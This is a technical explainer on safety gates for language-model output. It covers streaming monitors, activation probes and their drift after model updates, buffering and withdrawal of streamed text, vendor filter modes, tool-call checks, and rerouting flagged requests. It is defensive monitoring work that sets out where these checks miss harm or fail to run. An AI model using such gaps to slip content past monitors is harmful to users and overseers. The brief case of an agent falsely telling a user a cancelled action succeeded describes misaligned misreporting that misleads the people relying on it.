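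Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two pieces. It also flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, with rates between 4.5% and 15.2% on the individual sets. One of the five sets is the SentGuard team's own. On the other four, SentGuard flagged 90.7% of harmful answers within two pieces, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream. Their false positive rates were similar, at 8.1% for SentGuard and 8.5% for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream.

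On WildGuardTest, a version of SentGuard trained only on whole answers caught 61.3% of harmful answers within the first two pieces. Adding fragments to the training data raised this to 88.7%. Yu and colleagues take such results as a sign that SentGuard reacts soon after the evidence appears. However, their measure counts pieces from the start of the answer. If the harm begins in the fifth piece, a flag in the second counts as a success, even though the monitor had not yet seen any harmful text.

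### How much of the answer each monitor needs

| Monitor | When it flags | How early it flags harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Two risky tokens in a row | In the marked sentence in about 86% of cases |
| Streaming Content Monitor | *k* harmful tokens in total | After 18% of the tokens on average |
| StreamGuard (8B) | Two forecasts in a row above 0.5 | By the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases |
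| SentGuard | One piece rated uncertain or unsafe | After 5% to 27% of the tokens, depending on the test set |

The last column can't be used to rank the monitors because it mixes different measures on different answers. Percentages can also mislead because answers vary in length. SentGuard needed 26.69% of the tokens on BeaverTails but only 4.67% on WildGuardTest, where answers are much longer. These percentages and the average number of tokens saved imply that, on every test set, SentGuard read roughly 16 to 23 tokens before it raised a flag.

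Twenty tokens are barely enough for a model to accept a request and start on it. SentGuard also receives the user's question, so in these tests it is probably mostly recognising that the model is complying with a harmful request. This is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch an answer that changes direction after several paragraphs. Li and colleagues describe one such answer, which begins by saying that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and gives a guide for poachers. Their monitor caught the change, but a single example doesn't show how often it would.

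A monitor also has to keep pace with the model. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard takes 9.5 milliseconds per verdict on an H100 graphics processor, just under the 9.8 milliseconds that a Llama model of the same size takes to generate each token. The margin is wider with a smaller version of StreamGuard or a larger protected model. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per verdict, but it only has to give one about every ten tokens.

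### Stopping text that is not yet harmful

The argument for acting on a forecast is strongest when tokens go straight to the user, who may read harmful text before the monitor can flag it. One sentence can cause some kinds of harm, such as when a model gives a stalker someone's home address.

An operator who can specify the forbidden text exactly doesn't need a forecast. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a rule-based mechanism that enforces a narrow, declared policy exactly, whereas SentGuard, Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are only statistically effective. But such rules can't handle paraphrase or context, which is why operators use learned monitors.

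The main objection to stopping early is that the answer might have stayed harmless. A model may begin to comply and then warn the user or decline. StreamGuard's forecast also depends on how other models would continue the text, so it will overestimate the risk if the protected model refuses more often than they do. The choice of these models changes the results. With labels based on a small Llama model alone, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of harmful answers in time and 5.2% of the harmless ones on XSTest. With labels from a small Qwen model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. Early stops are also hard to review, because the stopped answer contains nothing that broke the policy.

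The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the answer will become harmful, *C* the cost of stopping a harmless answer, and *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through. If those are the only two options, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

A threshold of 0.5 treats missing a harmful answer and stopping a harmless one as equally bad. If missing a harmful answer is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1, and if it is only a quarter as bad, 0.8. These thresholds are right only if the score is a true probability for the service's own traffic, and StreamGuard's score may not be. An operator can test this by letting the model finish a sample of flagged answers without showing them to the user, then counting how many become harmful.

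The gate can also pause delivery while the model writes another sentence or two, then release the text if it proves harmless. An innocent user waits a moment instead of losing the whole answer. A forecast of harm alone is rarely a good enough reason to end an answer if the service can pause. If it can't, stopping early is justified for harms that a single sentence can cause, but hard to defend for milder ones.

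A gate can also have the model rewrite a flagged passage. The Qwen team connected Qwen3Guard-Stream to CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens. If the monitor flags the text, CARE discards those tokens and has the model rewrite the passage, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of a small Qwen model's answers that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The quality score also rose, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

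## Probes that read the model's internal activations

Each streaming monitor described so far is a separate language model that must process the text the protected model has just written. A probe avoids most of that work by using internal activations the protected model has already computed.

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which also reflect the tokens before it. The word "shoot" therefore gets different activations in a question about wedding photography than in a threat, and a simple formula can often tell such cases apart. The formula for a linear probe is

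*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*).

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds *b*. The result is a logit, *z*ₜ, which the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability. A logit of −4 means a 1.8% probability of harm, and a logit of +6 means 99.8%. Training sets only *w* and *b* and does not change the protected model. For a probe that reads several layers, the developer joins their lists of activations end to end.

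### Training on labels for whole exchanges

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe has to give a verdict after every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges (a prompt and its answer). Developers of streaming monitors faced the same mismatch. The team addressed it by changing how training scores the probe's mistakes, without labelling individual tokens.

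Suppose a model gives two answers to the same prompt, and both open with the same harmless paragraph about how banks verify callers. The first continues with advice for customers, the second with a script for a fraudster. Ordinary training applies the label of the whole exchange to every token, so the shared paragraph is labelled harmless in the first answer and harmful in the second, although its activations are identical. This penalises the probe for rating a harmless paragraph harmless whenever the answer later turns harmful. If the two cases are equally common, the probe minimises its loss by predicting a 50% chance of harm for the shared paragraph.

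StreamGuard forecasts how the answer will end, so 50% would be the right prediction for it. Cunningham and colleagues instead want the score to stay low until the harm appears, so they made two changes.

They first average the logits over the latest 16 tokens. A single technical term can produce a high logit in an innocent biology answer, and averaging stops it from determining the prediction by itself. They then give each position in the exchange its own share of the loss. With *z̄*ₜ for the averaged logit at token *t*, the share is

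*a*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*),

where the sum runs over all positions that count towards the loss. The shares add up to 1, and the positions that the probe finds most harmful get the largest ones. The constant *τ* controls how uneven the shares are. The team set it to 1; a very large value would bring back ordinary training, with equal shares.

In an invented example, an exchange has three positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and +2. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss from an ordinary average.

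| Label of the exchange | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well to score the opening low and flag the end. Ordinary training would penalise it heavily for the low opening scores, while the weighted loss gives those two positions almost no weight. If the exchange is harmless, the +2 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is about three times the ordinary one. This heavier penalty suits a streaming gate, where one flag can cut off the rest of the answer.

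The probe is still penalized if it rates everything harmless. If every position in a harmful exchange scored −4, the positions would have equal shares and the loss would be 4.02, the same as in ordinary training.

### The running average in deployment

To average over the latest 16 tokens, the service would have to store 16 logits for every answer in progress. In deployment, Anthropic uses an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number:

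*m*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*m*ₜ₋₁ + *αz*ₜ.

The weight *α* determines how much the newest token counts. The paper gives no value for it, so this example assumes 1/16. The average is −4 after a stretch of harmless text, and then one token scores +6. The average moves by a sixteenth of the difference, to −3.375, and drifts back towards −4 if the next tokens are harmless. If the tokens keep scoring +6, the average rises as follows.

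| Consecutive tokens at +6 | Running average |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | −4.000 |
| 1 | −3.375 |
| 4 | −1.725 |
| 7 | −0.365 |
| 8 | +0.033 |

The average crosses zero, the 50% mark, at the eighth token, after roughly six words. A plain average over 16 tokens would have crossed zero at the seventh. In practice, the threshold does not have to be zero.

A smaller *α* makes the probe steadier but slower to react. With *α* = 1/64, the same run would have to last 33 tokens before the average crossed zero, and a harmful passage of two short sentences might end before then. With *α* = 1/2, a single token at +6 would raise the average from −4 to +1.

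### Which parts of the design matter

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had asked to extract harmful answers. They measured how many harmful answers each classifier missed. For a fair comparison, they set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

They then removed or changed one part of the design at a time. The probe trained with neither averaging nor the weighted loss missed the largest number of harmful answers. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. They also tried a loss based on the highest score so far in the answer, which resembles how a streaming gate acts, but it did worse. One likely reason is that this loss trains the probe on only one position at a time.

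The best probe read all of the model's layers and missed about 1.4% of harmful answers. Probes that read fewer layers consistently missed more.

The probe using all layers beat a separate classifier built on a small internal model and came close to one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. An earlier experiment at Anthropic was less favourable to probes. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* makes different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so Anthropic's gate combines their scores.

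These results may understate the miss rate because a flag at any point counted as a success, even if it came after the harmful text. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all of them had the same flag rate on WildChat. General conversation contains few questions about pathogens or reagents, so a threshold that produces few false positives there can still flag a chemist's legitimate requests too often. An operator with many scientific users should measure false positives on those users' requests separately.

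### What a probe costs

To illustrate the computation required, the paper uses a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all layers reads 188,416 numbers per token and performs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations in total. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

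The comparison covers only the arithmetic. The service still has to collect activations from every layer while the model runs. These take up a lot of memory during training, and Anthropic found it faster to recompute them than to store and reload them. Even so, the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic puts the extra computation for its whole gate at about 1%, including the more compute-intensive classifier that examines exchanges the probe finds suspicious.

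### Long prompts and Google's probes

Google also runs probes in public versions of Gemini, informed by Google DeepMind research that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes in the paper are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read activations only from the prompt, at a single layer in the middle of the model.

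Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but the simplest probes failed on long prompts. The team built test prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by adding public code to short harmful and harmless requests.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
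| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request. If 100 tokens score +6 and 900,000 score −4, the average is −3.999. Taking the highest running average solves this, but any of the hundreds of thousands of averages could trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues also set *α* to 1/2, which lets a single high-scoring token trigger the probe. With that setting, the probe flagged 75% of a set of harmless conversations about security.

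An attention probe takes a weighted average across tokens, using learned weights, but a million tokens of code can still outweigh the request. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that computes this average within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

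The selected probe did about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about security, while Flash flagged 14.1%. But it missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several messages, compared with 13.5% for Flash. The overall score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The error bars are wide, so small differences between the better probes mean little.

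Google's poor results with linear probes do not apply directly to Anthropic's probe. Google trained its probe on plain averages and switched to a running average only after training, whereas Anthropic trained on smoothed logits with the weighted loss. Google's linear probe also did worse on public datasets than an equivalent one from earlier research, which Kramár and colleagues attribute to a training setup that suited larger probes. However, Anthropic cut off every exchange in its comparison at 20,000 tokens, so the results provide no evidence about prompts fifty times as long.

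Anthropic has since extended probes to cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying them to monitor Claude's internal activity, and SC Media reported that they run while Claude generates its response.

### When the model changes

Only someone who runs the protected model can attach a probe to it. A company that uses a model through another firm's API receives its text but not its activations, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or use a separate classifier.

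A probe is specific to one version of the model because each of its weights applies to a particular position in the list of activations. A new version may use those positions differently or have a list of a different length. Anthropic ran the experiments above on Sonnet 4, but its complete gate protects Sonnet 4.5, so it needs a probe that reads that model's activations.

Smaller updates can also degrade probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models in twelve ways. Duan mainly measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal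 data degraded most, and probes that separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones with similar wording degraded little.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The models therefore still represented the distinction, but in a different direction from the one the old probe measured. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same text through both versions of the model and learns to convert the new activations into the old format. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC.

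After a model update, a probe can flag many more harmless prompts, which users would notice at once, while its AUC stays the same. This happens if the update raises every score by the same amount, because the ranking of prompts doesn't change but more harmless ones cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this failure in 18 tests covering 16 updates of public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. After the update, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria.

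With a million harmless requests a day, that worst case would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. It is less clear how often to expect such a jump, because eight of the ten increases came from the first nine tests, which differed from the later nine in both the kind of update and how the models received the prompts.

The problem is easy to fix if the operator has kept the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. The operator runs them through the updated model and chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Duan's conversion of activations does not replace this step. When Shire and Kim tried it, it preserved the ranking, but one version left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

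After setting a new threshold, the operator also needs to rerun a labelled set of harmful prompts to check that the probe still catches them. If it catches fewer than before, it needs retraining. The stored harmless prompts also need protection from tampering, because changing a small share of them can make the new threshold far too lenient.

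## Checking the finished answer and deciding when users see it

The final check examines the complete text, unlike probes and streaming monitors, but it can only protect the user from text the service has not yet delivered.

### What the complete text adds

A streaming monitor can miss harm that is spread across an answer. A hospital's chatbot might mention a patient's age in one paragraph, her village in the next and her diagnosis in the last. Together these details may identify her, even though no single sentence does. Checking the complete text can also show that an answer is acceptable, for example when an alarming passage turns out to be a quotation that the model goes on to criticise. In the Qwen team's tests, checking the finished text improved F1 by about two points on average.

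The final check also has more time. Suppose a model writes a 300-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes six seconds. A streaming monitor that checks every ten tokens would run 30 times, so a single final check could use 30 times as much computation per run for the same total. The monitor would need to return a verdict every 0.2 seconds, which is too fast for GuardReasoner, the guard that takes about 0.8 seconds to write out its reasoning. As a final check, GuardReasoner would lengthen the six-second wait by only 13%.

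A gate can also compare the finished answer with other texts. Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot gate measures how close the answer is in meaning to the operator's confidential instructions, and blocks it if the similarity reaches 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It also measures how much the answer differs from a sample written in the chatbot's intended persona.

### Redacting, rewriting and human review

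If the final check finds nothing wrong, the gate passes the answer. Otherwise it can redact part of the answer, have the model generate a new version, withhold the answer or send it to a person for review.

Redaction works best when the harmful part can be separated from the rest, as when a letter remains useful without the customer's name. A dangerous recipe may still be dangerous with one step removed. Amazon's service replaces personal details with labels such as {NAME} and {EMAIL}. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a masked answer carries the same stop reason as a blocked one, "guardrail_intervened". An application that reads only this field could discard a usable answer. The service's detailed trace distinguishes the two cases, but it also contains the original names and addresses, so AWS advises against logging it with ordinary responses.

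A rewrite can fix an answer that redaction would ruin. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) describes a family of Polish language models and Guard, the gate around them. If a finished answer breaks a rule, Guard sends the model a repair prompt and checks the new version before delivering it. The second check is necessary because the model may repeat its mistake. A rewrite of similar length would roughly double the wait, from six seconds to twelve in the example above, so the gate also needs a limit on attempts.

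Withholding the answer is simpler, but the application still has to handle the result correctly. In Microsoft's service, a call without streaming normally returns no text if the filter blocks the answer. In rare cases, though, part of a long answer can come back, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The application therefore has to check why the answer ended rather than assume that any text it receives is complete.

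Human review suits doubtful cases that can wait. Ahmed and colleagues use it when an answer has drifted too far from the intended persona, because legitimate answers also vary and blocking every answer that drifts would be too strict. But a person takes minutes to review an answer, while a classifier takes milliseconds. If a gate flagged 1,095 answers a day, as in the earlier example, and each took two minutes to review, the operator would need about 37 hours of work a day. A customer waiting in a chat window would also need some reply in the meantime, so review before delivery is more practical for letters and reports than for live conversation.

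### How much harmful text gets out

Suppose the harmful text begins at token 200 of the 300-token answer, and only the final check catches it. If the service has streamed everything, the user has already received 100 harmful tokens. If the service always holds back the latest 25 tokens, the user has received 75. To block all of the harmful text, the service must hold back at least the last 100 tokens.

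The same calculation applies to a streaming monitor. If it flags the answer *d* tokens after harm begins and the service holds back *b* tokens, the user receives

max(0, *d* − *b*)

harmful tokens. At a generation speed of *v* tokens a second, the buffer delays the text by *b* / *v* seconds. With *d* = 40, *b* = 25 and *v* = 50, 15 harmful tokens reach the user and the delay is half a second. Fifteen tokens are about eleven words, enough for a street address. Holding 40 tokens would stop them all, at a cost of 0.8 seconds.

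The delay is most noticeable at the start. The answer begins half a second late but ends almost on time, because once the model finishes, the service can release the last held tokens as soon as they pass the check. The monitor's computing time adds to *d*, because the model keeps writing while the monitor runs. At 50 tokens a second, every tenth of a second adds five tokens.

The average value of *d* is a poor basis for choosing the buffer. Suppose a monitor flags nine out of ten harmful answers after 20 tokens and the tenth after 200, for an average of 38. A 38-token buffer would fully contain the first nine answers, but so would a 20-token buffer, and 162 harmful tokens from the tenth would still reach the user. The operator should look at the slowest detections and decide whether containing those answers is worth the extra delay.

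### Four ways to release an answer

The table applies these formulas to the 300-token answer, assuming that the monitor flags the text once it contains 40 harmful tokens and returns its verdict instantly. *N* is the length of the answer and *s* is the length of a sentence, here 20 tokens.

| Release method | Wait for the first text | Harmful tokens delivered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold the whole answer | *N* / *v* = 6 s | 0 |
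| Hold a short buffer of 25 tokens | *b* / *v* = 0.5 s | *d* − *b* = 15 |
| Release by sentence | *s* / *v* = 0.4 s | 20 to 39 |
| Stream at once and withdraw later | 0 s | *d* = 40 |

With sentence release, the user receives any harmful tokens in sentences that have already passed, and how many depends on where in a sentence the harm begins. The result looks worse than the short buffer's because this monitor needs two sentences' worth of evidence. If a single sentence is enough to detect the harm, as with a slur or a home address, the user receives none of it.

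Only holding the whole answer lets a gate redact or rewrite any part of it before the user reads it. This is sensible for short answers, since a 50-token reply takes only a second to generate. For long answers to ordinary questions, a short buffer is usually the better compromise if the monitor is fairly quick.

The operator can use the prompt check's result to set how long the service holds each answer. In the earlier example, the check flagged about 1,100 of a million daily requests. If the service held the whole answer only for those requests, the final check would have its full effect where it matters most, and more than 99.8% of users would wait only for the short buffer.

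### Sentence by sentence in PLLuM

Guard has a whole-answer mode and a streaming mode. In streaming mode, it collects tokens until the end of a sentence, checks the sentence and forwards it if it passes. At the first violation, it ends the stream and sends a refusal.

Guard doesn't try to repair answers in this mode, because the user may already have the beginning of the answer. Kocoń and colleagues note that a rewrite partway through would require the user's application to remove text already displayed. The gate could still rewrite the sentence it is holding, as the CARE system does with its 40 held tokens, but the new sentence would have to fit everything before it.

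False positives do more harm when the answer is streamed. If Guard wrongly flags a finished answer, the model gets another chance and the user may never know, but a wrongly flagged sentence in a stream stops the answer. Guard's classifier for verbal aggression had a precision of only 64% in testing, so more than a third of its flags were mistakes. About a quarter of the test items were aggressive. The share should be much lower in ordinary conversation, which should make the precision much lower too. An operator might reasonably use such a classifier to request rewrites but not to end streams.

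Guard as a whole did better on a separate set of 1,600 test items, with 97% precision and 92% recall on adversarial prompts. Kocoń and colleagues do not report results for each of the two modes, so we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy Guard loses by checking one sentence at a time.

Checking one sentence at a time can also cause long waits, because code and long lists may go on for some time without a full stop, and the user sees nothing new until one arrives. A check that receives only the newest sentence can miss harm that develops over two. Fixed-size chunks avoid the long waits, and including some earlier text in each check reduces the risk of missing harm.

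### Streaming modes from Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language models, checks output in fixed-size chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens, and each check also receives the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The `stream_first` setting determines whether the user gets a chunk before or after the check.

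The table compares NVIDIA's options with the modes in Microsoft's *Content streaming* and AWS's documentation for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails.

| Product and mode | When the user gets text | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | After the buffered text passes | The service blocks the text and returns an error |
| Azure, Asynchronous Filter | At once | The stream stops, with a signal within about 1,000 characters |
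| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | After the service scans one or more chunks | The service blocks or masks the text |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | At once | The service blocks later chunks and cannot mask |
| NeMo, output streaming off (default) | After the whole answer passes | The service withholds the answer |
| NeMo, `stream_first` on | Before the check on each chunk | The stream ends with an error |
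| NeMo, `stream_first` off | After each chunk passes | The stream ends and the user never gets the chunk |

By default, Azure and Bedrock check output before users see it. When an operator turns on output streaming in NeMo, the default is `stream_first`, which shows users the text before checking it. Turning on streaming therefore affects safety differently in NeMo, which someone moving an application between products could easily miss.

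With NVIDIA's default chunk and the same assumptions as before, checking text before streaming it delivers at most 39 harmful tokens, and only if harm begins near the end of a chunk. Streaming text before checking it delivers between 40 and 239, because the check doesn't run until a chunk is complete.

How much time `stream_first` saves is less clear. The configuration guide describes a buffer that fills to 200 tokens before the user receives anything, whether the setting is on or off. At 50 tokens a second, that would take four seconds. Switching `stream_first` off would then add only the check's running time, which is less than a tenth of a second for most of the guards in the earlier speed comparison. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* instead describes tokens going to the user as the model generates them. An operator should time both settings before accepting the additional exposure,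 since the saving may be very small.

That article also recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for detecting invented facts, because the check needs context, and 128 tokens for a faster response. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a much shorter default interval between checks for Amazon's agent service, 50 characters, or roughly a dozen tokens. Smaller pieces reach the user sooner but require more checks. At that interval, a 1,200-character answer would need 24. Kong, a gateway vendor, offers a similar setting, counted in tokens, for use with Amazon's checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* examines only the input by default, so the setting has no effect until the operator turns on output checks.

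Microsoft recommends its default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the Asynchronous Filter for uses such as internal development tools. Microsoft also offers customers some protection against copyright claims, but text that the Asynchronous Filter flags only after delivery may not qualify.

Developers may switch modes just because the text arrives slowly. AI SDK's troubleshooting guide *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* passes on users' advice to change from the default to the Asynchronous Filter. Whoever makes that change should also know who is responsible for removing harmful text afterwards.

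Even the default mode does not guarantee that the filter has run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the service completes the request without it and adds an error message to the results. The application has to look for that message, because the response otherwise reports success.

### What withdrawal can achieve

None of the three companies' services can delete text already on a user's screen. Microsoft recommends that the application redact it, and NVIDIA also leaves removal to the application.

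If the application does this promptly, withdrawal can remove harmful text that has been delivered but not yet read, because people read more slowly than models write. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and a reader manages five, or about four words. If harm begins at token 200 and the monitor flags it at token 240, the flag comes after 4.8 seconds, when the reader has reached token 24. The application can then remove the harmful passage long before the reader gets to it.

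Withdrawing text after it has been shown protects someone who would rather not read it, such as a person in distress who asked an innocent question. It does little against someone who wanted the harmful answer and can keep a copy. It also fails when the application reads the answer aloud as it arrives or passes it straight to another program. For dangerous instructions and private information, the service should hold text back rather than rely on withdrawal.

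The application also has to remove the passage from the conversation history. Otherwise the model may receive its own harmful text with the user's next message and build on it.

An application could avoid some of these problems by using Microsoft's asynchronous mode. Its messages include a `check_offset`, the position up to which the filter has fully checked the text. The application could buffer tokens as they arrive and display them only up to that point. It would also have to release the remaining text when the stream closes without a violation. In the trace of the question about color, the last `check_offset` was 506, although the final results covered the text up to character 571.

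### Tool calls have to wait

An agent's request to use a tool is also model output, but software acts on it. Once an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong customer, made a payment or published a post, deleting the agent's message doesn't undo the action. The gate therefore has to check each tool call before the tool runs, regardless of how it releases ordinary text.

Holding a tool call causes much less delay than holding an answer. The user isn't waiting to read the call, and a tool usually can't run until the model has finished writing it, so the only added delay is the time the check takes.

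An output check may not cover tool calls. A guardrail attached to a model call through Amazon's Converse interface examines ordinary text but not tool-call arguments, tool results or tool definitions. If an agent writes "I'll email the customer now" and puts the email itself in a tool argument, the guardrail checks the sentence but not the email. Cloudera's gate has a separate judge for tool calls, so an operator who turns on only the judge for finished answers would leave the calls unchecked.

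AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes a small program that runs just before each tool call, sends the arguments to a guardrail and cancels the call if the guardrail flags them. The sample code sends each text argument separately and ignores numbers, so a payment limit, for instance, needs its own rule. It also applies the guardrail's input policies to these arguments, although the model wrote them. An operator with stricter output policies should apply those instead.

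Even an accurate content classifier is not enough for tool calls. "Pay 5,000 to account 1234" contains nothing offensive or dangerous, and is wrong only if the agent has no authority to make the payment, or if the amount or account is wrong. The gate can check these points with fixed rules about who may do what, and use a classifier for free text such as the body of an email. According to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026), Amazon's gateway, which sits outside the agent's own code, enforces written access rules and can now also run guardrail checks on the input to each tool. A gateway covers every agent that connects through it, so the checks don't depend on each developer installing them.

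Calls that only look something up also need checking. A web search changes nothing on the user's account, but it sends the search terms, which may include a patient's name, to another company. The operator can make some actions reversible by having the agent save a draft or reserve a payment first. The gate can then allow the first step with few restrictions and apply its strictest check, or ask a person, before the step that can't be undone.

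When the gate cancels an agent's call, the agent may still tell the user that it sent the email or issued the refund. A classifier that reads only the answer's text would miss this false claim, so the final check also needs the list of calls that actually ran.

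## Merging the checks into one verdict

When an answer is complete, a gate may have a category from the prompt check, several hundred scores from a probe, and a yes or no from the final check. These results can disagree, and one may never arrive. The gate has to merge them into one verdict and then act on it.

A gate is easier to change if it keeps check results, the verdict and the action separate. A check result describes the content, for example "personal data, score 0.7". The verdict is whether the gate flags the content, and the action is what the user notices. An operator can then change the action for flagged medical answers from blocking to human review without changing any check's threshold.

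### From verdict to action

Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), a design record for software that connects websites to language models, lists five possible verdicts on a finished answer: allow, redact, retry, require approval and deny. After a redaction, the remaining checks still run, and any of them can deny the answer. On a retry, the model generates one new answer, and the software screens that too. A denial counts as a policy outcome rather than a failure of the model's provider, because the provider did return an answer.

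The first version of this design redacted answers only after another component had stored the original text in a cache, where it could stay for 24 hours. A user might therefore receive a masked password while the real one remained on the server. A day later, Netresearch moved the gate so that it ran before storage.

If checks return different actions, the gate should usually take the stricter one, since masking a name does nothing about a dangerous recipe in the same answer. The gate can also combine some actions, such as masking the name and sending the answer to a reviewer.

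### Answering with another model

AI developers now also send some flagged requests to a less capable model. This suits cases where the danger comes from the model's capability. For example, a student with a security assignment can still get a useful answer from an older model, but an attacker doesn't get the newest model's skill at finding security vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that check traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for signs of suspicious cyber activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. The request logs record which model answered.

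Anthropic chooses the action by topic. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which covers its most capable widely available models, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers the next tier.

| Model the user chose | Flagged topic | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
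| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Block |

In Anthropic's apps, rerouting is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. If users turn rerouting off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The checks also read files and search results, so text that someone else wrote can trigger rerouting.

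Developers who build on Anthropic's models have to request rerouting. According to *Refusals and fallback*, they can accept Anthropic's recommended model for each category or name up to three models, which the service tries in order. Some categories have no recommended model, so refusals in those categories stand. A refusal also stands if the replacement model is overloaded, though the response then includes the name of a model to retry. The response includes an entry for each attempt.

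A check can also flag an answer that the first model has partly written. If the service isn't streaming, the second model starts again without the partial text. This seems safer, because a model that continues a flagged passage may build on whatever was wrong with it. If the service is streaming, the second model continues from the existing text, because the service can't take back what it has already sent, and a second answer that ignored the first half would confuse the reader.

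For about an hour after a switch, the service can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail, but one false positive can then lower the quality of many answers.

OpenAI's newer documentation describes actions that go beyond a single request. Under *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic repeatedly looks suspicious can temporarily lose access to a model. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a milder action, in which the answer pauses for another check and continues if it passes. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

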